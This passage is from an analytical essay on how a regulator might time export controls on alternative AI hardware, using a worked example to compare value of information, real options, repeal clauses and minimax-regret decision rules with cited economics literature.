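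About 70% of alarms are false, because surprises are rare. The regulator should still act on them, since 29.6% is well above the 10.5% at which broadening beats waiting. After silence it should wait. Its costs are then:

| What happens | Probability | Cost | Share of expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, and a surprise comes | 4.0% | 30 | 1.2 |
| Alarm, but no surprise comes | 9.5% | 20 | 1.9 |
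| Silence, but a surprise comes | 1.0% | 200 | 2.0 |
| Silence, and no surprise comes | 85.5% | 0 | 0 |

The total is 5.1, so the system is worth up to 10 − 5.1 = 4.9.

Meteorologists value forecasts in nearly the same way. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which presents a system for predicting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, assumes that a user incurs a fixed cost for every alarm, true or false, and a larger loss for every missed event. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a longer-range weather model, traces this approach to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977), and divides the saving from a forecast by the saving from a perfect one. By that measure, the *MW-Nowcast* system scores 4.9 ÷ 8.5, or 58%.

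Weather forecasters can count hits and false alarms over thousands of places and times, but nobody has a record of past hardware surprises from which to estimate the regulator's 80% and 10%. The result that free information never hurts may also fail when people don't know how reliable the source is. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, show that the information's value can then be negative for someone who dislikes unknown odds. They cite an experiment in which most participants with that attitude behaved as if information had negative value. A regulator that wants to minimise expected cost can avoid this problem by using its best estimates of the two error rates, but the 4.9 is only as accurate as those estimates.

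### How many false alarms are too many

False alarms matter a great deal because there are 19 chances of no surprise for every chance of one. If the false-alarm rate is *f* and the system still catches 80% of surprises, the expected cost of following its signals is:

0.04 × 30 + 0.95 × *f* × 20 + 0.01 × 200 = 3.2 + 19*f*

At a false-alarm rate of 30%, this comes to 8.9, and the system is worth 1.1. The cost reaches 10, the same as waiting without any warning, when *f* is 6.8 ÷ 19, or about 36%. At that rate, the probability of a surprise after an alarm is 10.5%, the break-even point between waiting and broadening. If the false-alarm rate is any higher, the regulator should wait even after an alarm, so the system is worth nothing.

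The threshold depends on how much a false alarm costs. The calculation uses a cost of the full 20 for each one, but a regulator might drop a mistaken control as quickly as the US government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. If the regulator could limit the cost to 10, the system would be worth having up to a false-alarm rate of about 72%.

Missed surprises reduce the warning system's value more slowly than false alarms do. With false alarms back at 10%, each fall of ten percentage points in the detection rate lowers the value by 0.85, and the value reaches zero at a detection rate of about 22%. Rates far below 80% are plausible. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of tests for dangerous AI abilities, the chance of missing the point at which a system becomes dangerous rises from about 10% when testing stays sensitive throughout to 40% when it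 becomes much less sensitive at higher levels of danger. Hardware monitoring could have a similar weakness if analysts know how to recognise a better graphics processor but not a competitive machine of an unfamiliar kind. If the warning system missed 40% of surprises, it would be worth 3.2.

### Why preparing makes the warning less valuable

If the regulator can also prepare, it starts from an expected cost of 6 instead of 10.

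Perfect foresight still reduces the cost to 1.5. A regulator that knew the future would never choose to prepare, because broadening is cheaper if a surprise is coming and waiting is cheaper if it isn't. Perfect information is therefore worth 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, a little over half its earlier value.

The value of the warning system falls much further. After an alarm, the probability is 29.6%, and broadening costs 23.0 on average while preparing costs 25.7, so the regulator broadens. Without an alarm, the probability is 1.2%, and waiting costs 2.3 while preparing costs 2.9, so it waits. The choices and the expected cost of 5.1 are the same as before, but the system now saves only 0.9. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains that a study is worthwhile if its expected value exceeds its cost. A warning system priced at 2 would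 therefore be worth buying only if the regulator could not prepare.

A good hedge reduces the need to learn which state is true, because it does tolerably well in either. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) gives the example of a doctor treating a hand that may be sprained or broken. At first the doctor can only do nothing or put on a cast, and if the two injuries are equally likely, any information about which it is will help. Then the insurer starts to cover a cautious course of exercises, which is the best choice when the doctor is unsure. Weak evidence now has no value, because the doctor would prescribe the exercises with or without it.

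Preparing has the same effect here. It is the best choice at any probability between 1.7% and 25.7%, so a signal has value only if it can move the regulator's estimate from 5% to outside that range. The system that misses 40% of surprises moves the estimate only to 24% after an alarm and 2.3% after no alarm. The regulator should prepare in both cases, so the system's value falls from 3.2 with two options to zero with three.

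Preparing can also make some information more valuable. Whitmeyer proves that adding an option raises the value of every kind of information, whatever the starting beliefs, only under a restrictive condition, which preparing does not meet. But it can still raise the value of a particular warning system. If the starting probability were 1%, an alarm from the original system would raise it to 7.5%. That is too low to justify broadening, so a regulator with two options would ignore the alarm. A regulator that could also take the less drastic step of preparing would do so after an alarm, and the system would save it about 0.7.

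### Disagreement about the starting probability

All these values depend on the starting probability, which is the number that the regulator is least sure of. The table shows how they change, assuming that the warning system keeps its 80% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate:

| Starting probability | Perfect information, without preparing | Warning system, without preparing | Perfect information, with preparing | Warning system, with preparing |
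|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 2% | 3.4 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 11.8 | 7.0 | 2.5 |

Two analysts who put the probability at 2% and 10% would both wait if they could not prepare, but one would value the same warning system about 15 times as highly as the other. The gap is smaller when all three options are available, because they would then value the system at 1.3 and 2.5.

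Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, argues that relying on one probability makes such results look more precise than the evidence justifies. One remedy is to calculate the value for every probability consistent with the evidence and report the range of results. Checking only the lowest and highest probabilities is not enough, because Iskandar proves that the lowest value of perfect information is always at one of these ends, but the highest may be between them. For example, if the probabilities run from 1% to 20% and the regulator cannot prepare, perfect information is worth 1.7 at 1%, 17.9 at 10.5% and 16 at 20%.

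The value of learning peaks at 10.5% because the regulator is then indifferent between waiting and broadening the controls, so it gains most from finding out which is right. A regulator that finds its decision hard therefore has a better reason to commission research than one that only knows little about the technology.

A range of values can still be enough to decide whether to buy information. Perfect information would be worth buying at every probability from 1% to 20% if its price were 1, and at none of them if its price were 20.

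### Experts who share the same errors

A regulator would probably consult several experts and treat their agreement as stronger evidence than one opinion. How much stronger depends on whether they make their mistakes independently. Specialists in AI hardware may make the same mistakes because they read many of the same papers and talk to the same companies. In the 1980s, experts broadly shared the mistaken view that optical lithography was near its limit.

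*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* finds that overlap of this kind can greatly reduce the value of information, and that each extra source may add much less than the one before. In the example, suppose two agencies each run a warning system with the original error rates, and the regulator can prepare. If their errors are independent, the regulator should broaden after two alarms, prepare after one and wait after none. The pair is worth 2.8, three times as much as one system alone. If both agencies rely on the same intelligence source and always agree, the second system adds nothing.

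A regulator that mistook the copy for an independent source could do worse than with no warning at all. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 20%. One alarm raises the probability of a surprise to 17%, so the regulator should prepare. If it believes two independent systems have sounded, it will calculate a probability of 46% and broaden instead. Following that rule leads to an average loss of 7.0, compared with 6.0 for preparing without any warning and about 5.7 for reading the signals correctly.

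Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, find the same effect in a model of people advised by an AI system. A doctor, for example, may count a test result twice because she doesn't realise that the AI's recommendation already takes it into account. In their model, this mistake can make an informative signal harmful. The proof that free information cannot hurt still holds, but Skyrms points out that it assumes decision makers will interpret the evidence correctly and choose the best option. That is a strong assumption for a government agency weighing reports from several sources.

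### Information that comes too late

The proof also assumes that learning takes no time and does not disturb the thing being studied. Skyrms illustrates the second assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it is. Delay is the more obvious problem for hardware controls, since a regulator that waits for a study to finish before deciding cannot get that time back by ignoring the results.

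Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, estimate the cost of delay in testing a hypothetical toxic chemical. They compare a rough test that takes one year and costs $5,000 with a more precise one that takes five years and costs $5 million. One hypothetical regulator acts only when confident that the risk exceeds a target. In the scenario with the most uncertainty about toxicity, if results came at once, the precise test would be worth $36.7 billion to this regulator and the rough one $31.4 billion. After accounting for the delays, the rough test is worth more, at $28.9 billion compared with $23.1 billion for the precise one.

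A second hypothetical regulator weighs the costs of control against the benefits to health, and can act immediately on what it already knows. For this regulator, waiting five years for the precise test raises expected costs by about $2.3 billion, while using the rough test lowers them by about $7.0 billion. In two other scenarios, however, the precise test is worth more than the rough one to the regulator with the target, despite the delay.

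The warning system for hardware has the same problem. Its value is 4.9 if every true alarm comes early enough for the regulator to broaden controls at a cost of 30, the same as acting today. If China conceals a breakthrough for a year or two, as CSIS expects, the alarm may come after much of the damage is done. If broadening after a late alarm costs 115 when the surprise is real, and the regulator has no option to prepare, the system's value falls to 1.5, even though it detects as many surprises and raises no more false alarms. If late broadening costs more than about 152, the alarms are not worth acting on and the system is worth nothing.

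## Real options when both action and delay are hard to undo

The worked example has a single decision date, so it leaves out the value of being able to reconsider later. Economists call this ability a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right but not the obligation to buy an asset at a fixed price. Whether real options give governments a reason to wait, as people often argue, depends on which is harder to undo, the control or the damage it would have prevented.

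### Where option value comes from

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a firm that could build a factory for $800. The factory would make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, a factory built today would bring in revenue worth $1,100 on average, for a profit of $300.

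That looks like a good investment, but the firm would do better to wait a year and build only if the price rises. Its expected profit would then be worth $386 today. Waiting loses the first year's sales, but if the price falls, it saves the firm from spending $800 on a factory worth $550. The option value, which is the value of keeping the choice open until more is known, is $86 here. It would be zero if the firm could always get its $800 back, or if it had to build now or never.

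Environmental economists had reached a similar idea. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about the environmental costs of an activity can reduce its net benefits, so an efficient policy will often restrict the activity. Claude Henry published a related result the same year. The financial version of the theory developed separately and became widely known through Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book, *Investment under Uncertainty*.

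The same reasoning can therefore support opposite policies. Clearing a forest cannot be undone, so option value is a reason to restrict developers who want to do it. But option value is also a reason for a government to delay making power stations buy expensive equipment, since the purchase cannot be undone. Hardware controls raise both problems, because imposing them and delaying them can each be hard to undo.

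### Two measures that are easy to confuse

Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) shows that the environmental and financial traditions measure different things. Quasi-option value, the environmental measure, is what a decision maker gains from learning, given that they have postponed the decision. Dixit and Pindyck's option value, the financial measure, is what they gain from being able to postpone, given that they will learn.

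The worked example can illustrate the difference with one more invented number. Suppose that never responding to a hardware surprise would cost 500, compared with 200 for responding late. If the probability of a surprise is 5% and the regulator cannot prepare, its position is as follows:

| Situation | Best plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator must broaden now or never | Broaden now | 20.5 |
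| It has postponed, but will learn nothing before choosing | Never broaden | 25 |
| It has postponed, and will learn whether a surprise has come | Broaden only after a surprise | 10 |

The quasi-option value is 25 − 10 = 15, and Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 20.5 − 10 = 10.5. The difference of 4.5 is what the regulator would gain by broadening now instead of never.

Either measure leads to the right decision if the regulator uses it correctly. Under Traeger's rule for quasi-option value, the regulator should act now only if the gain from acting now rather than never exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of postponing without learning. The gain is 4.5, the quasi-option value is 15 and postponing without learning is worth nothing, so the regulator should wait. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is simpler to apply because a positive value means that postponing is better. An official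 who reported the quasi-option value of 15 as the net benefit of waiting would overstate that benefit by more than 40%.

### Sunk costs against lasting damage

Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) describes two irreversibilities that push in opposite directions. A new policy usually imposes sunk costs, which nobody can recover, such as the price of a filter fitted to a coal plant. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis that ignores the chance to wait will therefore favour acting too soon. But pollution may also do lasting damage while a policy is delayed, and an analysis that ignores this will favour acting too late.

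In Pindyck's numerical example, a policy costing $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year of a pollutant that decays by 2% a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year. In ten years, society will learn whether the annual harm per ton from then on is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. Adopting the policy today has a net benefit of $0.5 billion, but waiting ten years and adopting it only if the harm is $30 is worth $87 million more. If the pollutant decays by only 1% a year, the damage lasts longer, and adopting the policy today is worth $162 million more than waiting.

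For hardware controls, lost customers are the clearest sunk cost, and the lasting damage is a rival industry with tools and know-how that nobody can take back. In the worked example, the two sides are:

- Cost of broadening too early: 0.95 × 20 = 19, the burden that proves unnecessary if no surprise comes.
- Benefit of broadening early: 0.05 × (200 − 30) = 8.5, the damage avoided if one does.

Waiting is better by 10.5, which is again Dixit and Pindyck's option value. The result depends heavily on how bad a late response would be. If the loss from waiting were 410 after a surprise instead of 200, acting and waiting would be equally good.

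Pindyck also derives a "good news principle" that could mislead a regulator. When he widens the range of possible harm to $0 or $40 per ton, keeping the average at $20, the advantage of waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million. The increase comes entirely from the good outcome, in which society avoids paying for a policy it doesn't need, because society would adopt the policy in the bad outcome anyway.

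The severity of a hardware surprise still matters for timing. Pindyck holds the average harm constant, so a worse bad outcome always comes with a better good one. But if a surprise becomes more damaging and no less likely, the average loss rises, which strengthens the case for early action.

Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that both the costs and the benefits of early action grow with the amount of uncertainty and the rate at which it will be resolved. A regulator that expects decisive photonics experiments next year has more reason to wait than one that expects a decade of ambiguous results. The regulator also learns less by waiting if China conceals its breakthroughs.

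Theory alone can't settle whether the difficulty of undoing action or of undoing delay matters more. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes a model by the economist Charles Kolstad in which pollution is permanent. If the policy has no sunk cost, faster learning is a reason to pollute less at first. If part of the cost is sunk, uncertainty can either raise or lower the best initial level of pollution.

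### How large the benefit must be

A regulator that can act at any time needs to know how large the benefit of acting must become before it should stop waiting. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, derived a rule for investment projects, and Pindyck's 1998 paper reaches the same multiple for environmental policy. The rule uses these quantities:

- *V* is the present value of the benefits of acting today.
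- *I* is the sunk cost of acting.
- *V\** is the level of *V* at which the regulator should act.
- *F(V)* is the value of the option to act.
- *r* is the yearly interest rate.
- *δ* is the forgone-benefit rate, the share of *V* that each year of delay gives up.
- *σ* is the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in *V*.

In the model, *V* changes by random percentages as news arrives. For a risk-neutral regulator, *V* grows at an average rate of *r* − *δ* a year.

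The option pays nothing while the regulator waits, so its expected growth in value must equal the interest rate. Writing *F′* and *F″* for the first and second derivatives of *F*, this condition is:

½*σ*²*V*²*F″* + (*r* − *δ*)*VF′* − *rF* = 0

An option to obtain a worthless benefit is itself worthless, so *F*(0) = 0. The solutions that meet this condition have the form *F* = *aV*^*b*, where *a* is a constant and *b* is:

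*b* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √{[(*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½]² + 2*r*/*σ*²}

Two more conditions hold at the moment of acting. The regulator gives up the option and receives the benefit minus the cost, so *aV\**^*b* = *V\** − *I*. The slopes of the two sides must also match, so *baV\**^(*b* − 1) = 1, because otherwise the regulator could do better by acting at a slightly different level of *V*. Dividing one equation by the other gives *V\** − *I* = *V\**/*b*, and therefore:

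*V\** = *b*/(*b* − 1) × *I*

An ordinary cost-benefit test would set the threshold at *V\** = *I*, where the benefit equals the sunk cost. With *r* and *δ* both at 4% and volatility at 20%, *b* is 2, so the benefit must reach twice the sunk cost. At 40% volatility, *b* falls to 1.37 and the benefit must reach 3.7 times the sunk cost.

These figures assume that the regulator can always act later. McDonald and Siegel also consider an opportunity that might suddenly become worthless, and show that the yearly chance of this should be added to the discount rate. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that acting stops being useful, perhaps because a rival has obtained all the tools it needs. If the average growth of *V* up to that point is still zero, *r* and *δ* in the formula both become 14%. At 20% volatility, *b* rises to 3.19 and the multiple falls to 1.46.

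In the worked example, broadening has a sunk cost of 20 and saves 190 if a surprise comes, so *V* is 190 times the probability. The multiples then imply these thresholds for broadening, if the only alternative is to wait:

| Volatility | Yearly chance of losing the opportunity | Required multiple | Probability of a surprise at which to broaden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cost-benefit test | None | 1.00 | 10.5% |
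| 20% | None | 2.00 | 21.1% |
| 20% | 10% | 1.46 | 15.3% |
| 40% | None | 3.73 | 39.3% |
| 40% | 10% | 2.09 | 22.0% |

At the assumed 5% chance of a surprise, broadening fails every test because its benefit of 9.5 is less than half its cost. Preparing costs 2 and saves 120 if a surprise comes, so its benefit is 6, or three times its cost. That is enough in every row except the one with 40% volatility and no risk of losing the opportunity, where a regulator should put off even the drafting.

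The percentages are rough. In the model, the benefit of acting changes gradually, but a hardware breakthrough could change it overnight. The model also lets *V* rise without limit, although a probability can't exceed 100%. Investors can estimate a share's volatility from its past prices, but there is no such record for the benefit of controlling photonic chips. The discount rate is also hard to set. Pindyck (1990) notes that when no traded asset carries the same risk as the project, theory doesn't determine the right rate without further assumptions about attitudes to risk.

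The formula also assumes that a control is permanent once imposed, so the multiple never falls below 1, however likely the regulator is to lose its chance to act. If the regulator can lift the control and recover some of the cost, acting early also keeps a choice open.

### What a repeal clause changes

Suppose that the wider rule contains a repeal clause, which ends it if no surprise has come by a certain date, and that this recovers half of the 20. Broadening then costs 10 if no surprise comes and still costs 30 if one does:

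0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 10 = 11.0

The expected cost of waiting is 10, so broadening is now only slightly worse than waiting. The break-even probability between the two falls from 10.5% to 10/180, or 5.6%, and the break-even probability between broadening and preparing falls from 25.7% to 13.3%. At the assumed probability of 5%, though, preparing still has an expected cost of only 6, and broadening would match it only if the clause recovered about 76% of the burden.

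In Pindyck's 2001 model, being able to recover a small part of a policy's cost may also make no difference. Suppose society adopts the pollution policy now and learns in ten years that the harm is low. Lifting the policy would let emissions resume, so it is worthwhile only if it recovers more than 62.5% of the original $2 billion cost. Adopting the policy today is better than waiting only if the recoverable share is at least about 75%. At 90%, immediate adoption is better by $98 million.

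Recovering even half may be optimistic for export controls, since lost customers may never return. Pindyck points out that companies that expect a policy to end may delay costly adjustments, which raises the recoverable share. For example, an American toolmaker might keep its sales staff in China. But its customers could still look for other suppliers, since they would have no guarantee that the rule would lapse.

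A study of climate policy also supports temporary measures. Pindyck's 1998 paper reports that Kolstad found temporary emissions cuts better than permanent ones in a model with learning.

A regulator can also reduce the sunk cost by starting with a narrower rule. In another version of Pindyck's 2001 model, society can choose how far to cut emissions, and each further ton costs more to remove. Waiting is better by $68 million if the first ton costs $4,000, but a partial cut today is better by $76 million if it costs $1,000. A comparable hardware rule might cover only equipment made specially for photonic processors, though that would do little if a rival could make competitive hardware with general-purpose tools.

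### The case for acting in 2022

Two months after the October 2022 controls, Rasser and Wolf considered the objection that the United States had used its influence too early. The computing power needed for the final training run of a machine learning model was doubling about every ten months. If that trend continued, Chinese developers would depend more on foreign chips each year, and a later ban might restrain them more.

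In the formula, this means *V* is growing. If *V* grows by 2% a year and the interest rate stays at 4%, the forgone-benefit rate falls to 2%. At 20% volatility, the required multiple then rises from 2.0 to 3.4. If *V* grew at 4% or more forever, the regulator should never act, because the benefit of acting next year would always be greater. No real benefit grows at that rate forever, so anyone raising the objection needs to explain when the growth will stop.

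The first of Rasser and Wolf's two main replies was that forecasts of technology are unreliable, especially when the other country hides its progress and joint research is declining. On its own this is a weak argument for acting, because uncertainty normally makes waiting more valuable. The argument is stronger if US officials would be no better at recognising the right moment later, because they would then gain little by waiting. Rasser and Wolf do claim this, calling the ability to judge when to act in future "too tenuous and risky".

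They also replied that AI might come to need less computing power. The cost of large training runs gave researchers a strong incentive to find cheaper methods, such as reusing earlier training or combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. A drop in the computing power needed would be a reason not to delay, since the controls would be useful only while computing power was scarce, but it would also reduce the total benefit of controls imposed in 2022.

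The effect on timing depends on who loses the benefit. Take a control whose benefit averages the same amount each year, with 20% volatility and a 4% interest rate. If nothing threatens the benefit, the regulator should act once it reaches 8% of the sunk cost per year. Now add a 10% yearly chance that the benefit disappears:

- If it disappears whether or not the regulator has already acted, as it would if AI stopped needing many chips, the yearly benefit must reach about 20% of the sunk cost.
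- If it disappears only for a regulator that has not yet acted, as it would if China finished buying the tools it needed, about 6% is enough.

Falling demand for computing power is therefore a doubtful reason to have acted in 2022. The danger that Chinese companies would stockpile chips and tools is a much better reason, and later purchases showed that the danger was real.

The case for acting in 2022 does not carry over directly to alternative hardware. Chinese companies were already buying advanced chips for AI, so every month of delay let them buy more. Today there is no competitive photonic processor to withhold, so delay does harm only if a rival is using the time to acquire tools and skills that it will need later.

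### Two readings of the same theory

Writers on AI regulation have used real options to argue for both waiting and acting. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart 2025, American Enterprise Institute) argues that a regulator holds an option whenever it has the power to act but has not used it. Passing a law uses up some of that flexibility, so the law's benefits should cover the loss. When a technology is new, Rinehart concludes, the best response to a gap between technology and law is often to wait and see where problems arise.

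In the Harvard Kennedy School working paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) treat regulation itself as the investment. Once a rule exists, the government can expand, revise or abandon it as evidence arrives. They think policymakers should err on the side of caution because some possible harms from AI are near-existential, but should also monitor the results and be willing to reopen earlier decisions.

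Both sides value flexibility, but they disagree about whether acting or waiting preserves it. Rinehart's argument for waiting works best when a government can still act effectively later and would find a law hard to remove. If the harm would be permanent and the government would revise a bad rule, Gibson and Tang's argument for acting early is stronger. Rinehart was writing about AI bills generally and was most critical of rushed state laws. He also relies on existing powers, such as consumer protection and product recalls, to deal with problems in the meantime. Governments have fewer such powers over alternative hardware, since most older chipmaking tools are uncontrolled.

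In the worked example, Rinehart's advice is closest to waiting, which has an expected cost of 10. Gibson and Tang's is closest to broadening with a repeal clause, which has an expected cost of 11.0. Because the numbers are invented, this small difference doesn't mean much. Preparing has a lower expected cost than either, at 6. For AI policy in general, the essay *Radical Optionality* similarly recommends that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while building their ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

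Rinehart accepts that when a regulator keeps its options open, businesses face regulatory uncertainty, and companies can respond by waiting too. Pindyck argued in a 1990 paper that stable, credible policy may do more than tax incentives to encourage investment. A photonics company that knows of a drafted rule might delay building a factory even if the rule never comes into force. The worked example leaves out the cost of this uncertainty to companies. If it added more than 4 to the cost of preparing, waiting would be the cheapest choice at 5%.

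### When a staged decision is not an option

Adner and Levinthal (2004) warn in *What Is Not a Real Option* that splitting an investment into stages does not make it an option. The flexibility comes from being able to stop, which organisations often find difficult. The holder of a financial option can see its market price, cannot influence the value of the underlying asset, and usually faces a fixed expiry date. A company developing a new technology may face none of these conditions.

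The option to stop a project is hard to use mainly because nobody can prove that the project has failed. If a prototype misses its target, the company has learned only that it did not work with this much time and money. It might still succeed with another year, another design or another group of customers. The project's managers often have their own reasons to continue, so the company may keep paying for the option to stop without ever using it.

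A repeal clause could fail in the same way. No experiment can show that photonic hardware will never compete with digital chips, so if the clause ends the control only when "the threat has passed", officials can always argue that it has not, and the regulator will recover none of the 20. A fixed end date, with a new decision needed to renew the rule, would be harder to ignore. But Adner and Levinthal point out that strict criteria for stopping can make a company abandon useful discoveries. A control with a fixed end date might similarly lapse shortly before a surprise.

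Preparing a rule in advance looks more like a true option. The regulator risks only the cost of drafting, progress in hardware depends mostly on other people, and the regulator doesn't have to bring the rule into force. But if someone concealed a breakthrough, the regulator would have no sign that it was time to use the draft.

The draft must also be useful after a surprise. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a company that can deploy an AI system, run a small pilot or wait. The pilot is better than waiting only if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs, and high uncertainty alone does not justify it. In the worked example, the draft reduces the loss after a surprise by 120. If the surprise has a 5% probability, the draft must reduce the loss by at least 40 to justify its cost of 2. A draft written around today's photonic designs might fall short of 40 if the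 surprise were an analogue chip.

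## Minimax regret: choosing without probabilities

Expected cost, the value of information and option value all depend on the probability of a hardware surprise, which nobody can reliably estimate. The minimax-regret rule doesn't use that probability. In the worked example, it selects broadening now, the option with the highest expected cost.

### Regret and the rule

Regret is the cost of a choice minus the cost of the best choice for the state that occurs. If *C(a, s)* is again the cost of option *a* in state *s*, then:

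*R(a, s)* = *C(a, s)* − min over *b* of *C(b, s)*

The rule is to find each option's largest regret over the possible states and choose the option for which that figure is smallest:

choose *a* to minimise max over *s* of *R(a, s)*

The American statistician Leonard Savage published the rule in 1951, adapting an earlier one by Abraham Wald. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) preferred the word "loss", partly because "regret" suggests that people always find out how much they lost by their choice. A regulator that broadens controls, for example, may never learn whether it needed to.

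In the example, the best choice is broadening, at 30, if a surprise comes and waiting, at 0, if none does. Subtracting these from the original costs gives the regrets:

| Option | Regret if a surprise comes | Regret if none comes | Largest regret | Expected cost at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broaden now | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20.5 |
| Prepare | 52 | 2 | 52 | 6.0 |
| Wait | 170 | 0 | 170 | 10.0 |

The rule selects broadening, whereas expected cost selects preparing, because the rule depends only on each option's largest regret. The subtraction alone wouldn't change the choice. At 5%, each option's average regret is exactly 1.5 below its expected cost, so averaging regrets would still favour preparing.

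### Why not minimise the worst cost?

Wald's rule minimises the worst cost rather than the largest regret. It also selects broadening here, since the worst costs are 30 for broadening, 82 for preparing and 200 for waiting. The two rules can differ when one state is bad whatever the regulator does. Suppose wider controls barely work, so that a surprise costs 180 after broadening, 190 after preparing and 200 after waiting. Wald's rule still selects broadening, which saves 10 compared with preparing if a surprise comes but costs 18 more if none does. Minimax regret selects preparing, which has a largest regret of 10, compared with 20 for each of the other options. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a reason for planners to use regret, since a disaster that no option can do much about should not settle the decision.

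Savage had another objection to Wald's version. Someone whose ladder may be defective loses 1 by replacing it. If they use it instead, they lose 10 through injuries if it is defective and gain 1 if it is sound. Anyone who minimises the worst possible loss will replace the ladder, however strong the test evidence that it is sound.

The warning system with 80% detection and 10% false alarms shows the same difference. A regulator using it would broaden controls after an alarm and prepare otherwise. If a surprise comes, this policy costs 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 82 = 40.4 on average, which is more than the 30 for broadening at once, so a regulator following Wald's rule would ignore the system. The policy's average regret, however, is 10.4 if a surprise comes and 3.8 if none does. Both are below 20, so a regulator following Savage's rule would use the system, provided the alarms came in time.

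### A 5% state counts as much as a 95% state

The regret table does not depend on the probability of a surprise, so it would be the same at 95% or at one in a thousand. Minimax regret selects broadening even at one in a thousand, though broadening then has an expected cost of 20.0, compared with 2.1 for preparing and 0.2 for waiting.

In the 1950s, Savage gave a counterexample to his own rule. He imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Wrongly accepting the bet and wrongly refusing it lead to equal regret, so following the rule means tossing a coin. Savage thought almost anyone would prefer to bet against obsolescence.

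Because minimax regret ignores likelihood, its answer depends heavily on which states are included. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, studied the rule's use in deciding how much electricity generating capacity Great Britain should procure. He proved that, for a choice along a single scale with costs of the usual curved shape, two extreme scenarios determine the answer, and the others have no effect unless they become more extreme. In the hardware example, an official might add a third state in which no surprise comes and broadening starts a trade dispute that brings its cost to 60. The rule would then favor preparing, with a maximum regret of 52 against 60 for broadening, even if everyone considers the dispute very unlikely.

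One way to soften this is to give less credible states less weight. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, multiply each state's regret by a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how fully the state belongs among the possibilities. Unlike probabilities, these weights need not add up to one. Suppose the no-surprise state has a weight of 1 and the surprise has a weight of *w*. The largest weighted regrets are then 20 for broadening, 170*w* for waiting, and the larger of 52*w* and 2 for preparing. Preparing wins for any *w* between about 0.012 and 0.38. Somebody still has to choose *w*, but a rough judgement may be enough.

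Dominitz and Manski also allow for a catch-all state that nobody has described. Suppose *w* is 0.2, and in an undescribed state with a weight of 0.1, preparing might cost up to 300 more than broadening. The weighted regret of preparing could then reach 30, so the rule would favour broadening. This reasoning is a version of the precautionary principle, which favours options less exposed to unpleasant surprises. But broadening may not be such an option, because an unforeseen reaction by allies or rivals could make wider controls the worse choice.

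### How much premature controls would cost

The rule removes the argument about probability, but the choice still depends on the costs. Call the cost of premature controls *k*, and leave the residual loss of 10 after a surprise unchanged. Broadening then costs *k* + 10 if a surprise comes and *k* if none does. As long as broadening remains the best response to a surprise, the largest regrets are:

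- Broaden now: *k*
- Prepare: 82 − (*k* + 10) = 72 − *k*
- Wait: 200 − (*k* + 10) = 190 − *k*

A higher *k* makes broadening less attractive by raising its regret and lowering that of the alternatives. Broadening has the lowest maximum regret when *k* is below 36, and preparing does when *k* is above 36. For a regulator minimising expected cost at a 5% probability, broadening is better than preparing only if *k* is below 5.5. The two methods therefore lead to different choices when *k* is between 5.5 and 36.

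Evidence on the cost of premature controls could therefore reverse the minimax-regret choice. If controls on older chipmaking tools had side effects like those in the New York Fed study, a cost of 40 would be no less plausible than one of 20.

The loss from waiting is just as uncertain but matters much less here. Even if it were 100 instead of 200, the largest regret from waiting would still be 70. Waiting would be the minimax-regret choice only if that loss were below 50.

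### Rejected options can change the choice

Suppose *k* is 35. Broadening narrowly then beats preparing, with a maximum regret of 35 against 37. An official proposes a fourth option, relaxing the existing controls, which would lose 400 if a surprise came and gain 10 if none did.

| Option | Largest regret with three options | Largest regret with four options |
|---|---|---|
| Broaden now | 35 | 45 |
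| Prepare | 37 | 37 |
| Wait | 155 | 155 |
| Relax existing controls | not available | 355 |

Relaxing the controls loses by a wide margin under minimax regret, but adding it to the options puts preparing ahead of broadening, with a maximum regret of 37 against 45. Relaxing would be best if no surprise came, so adding it raises every other option's regret in that state by 10. This raises broadening's maximum regret, which occurs in that state, but not preparing's, which occurs if a surprise comes.

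This is called menu dependence. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised it as an objection to the rule, and Savage agreed that a shopper would be absurd to switch from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also had goose. Savage replied that the rule was a rule of thumb for cases in which people could not say what "best" meant, and that nobody claimed it found the best option. He said a committee with divided tastes might reasonably switch to duck as a compromise.

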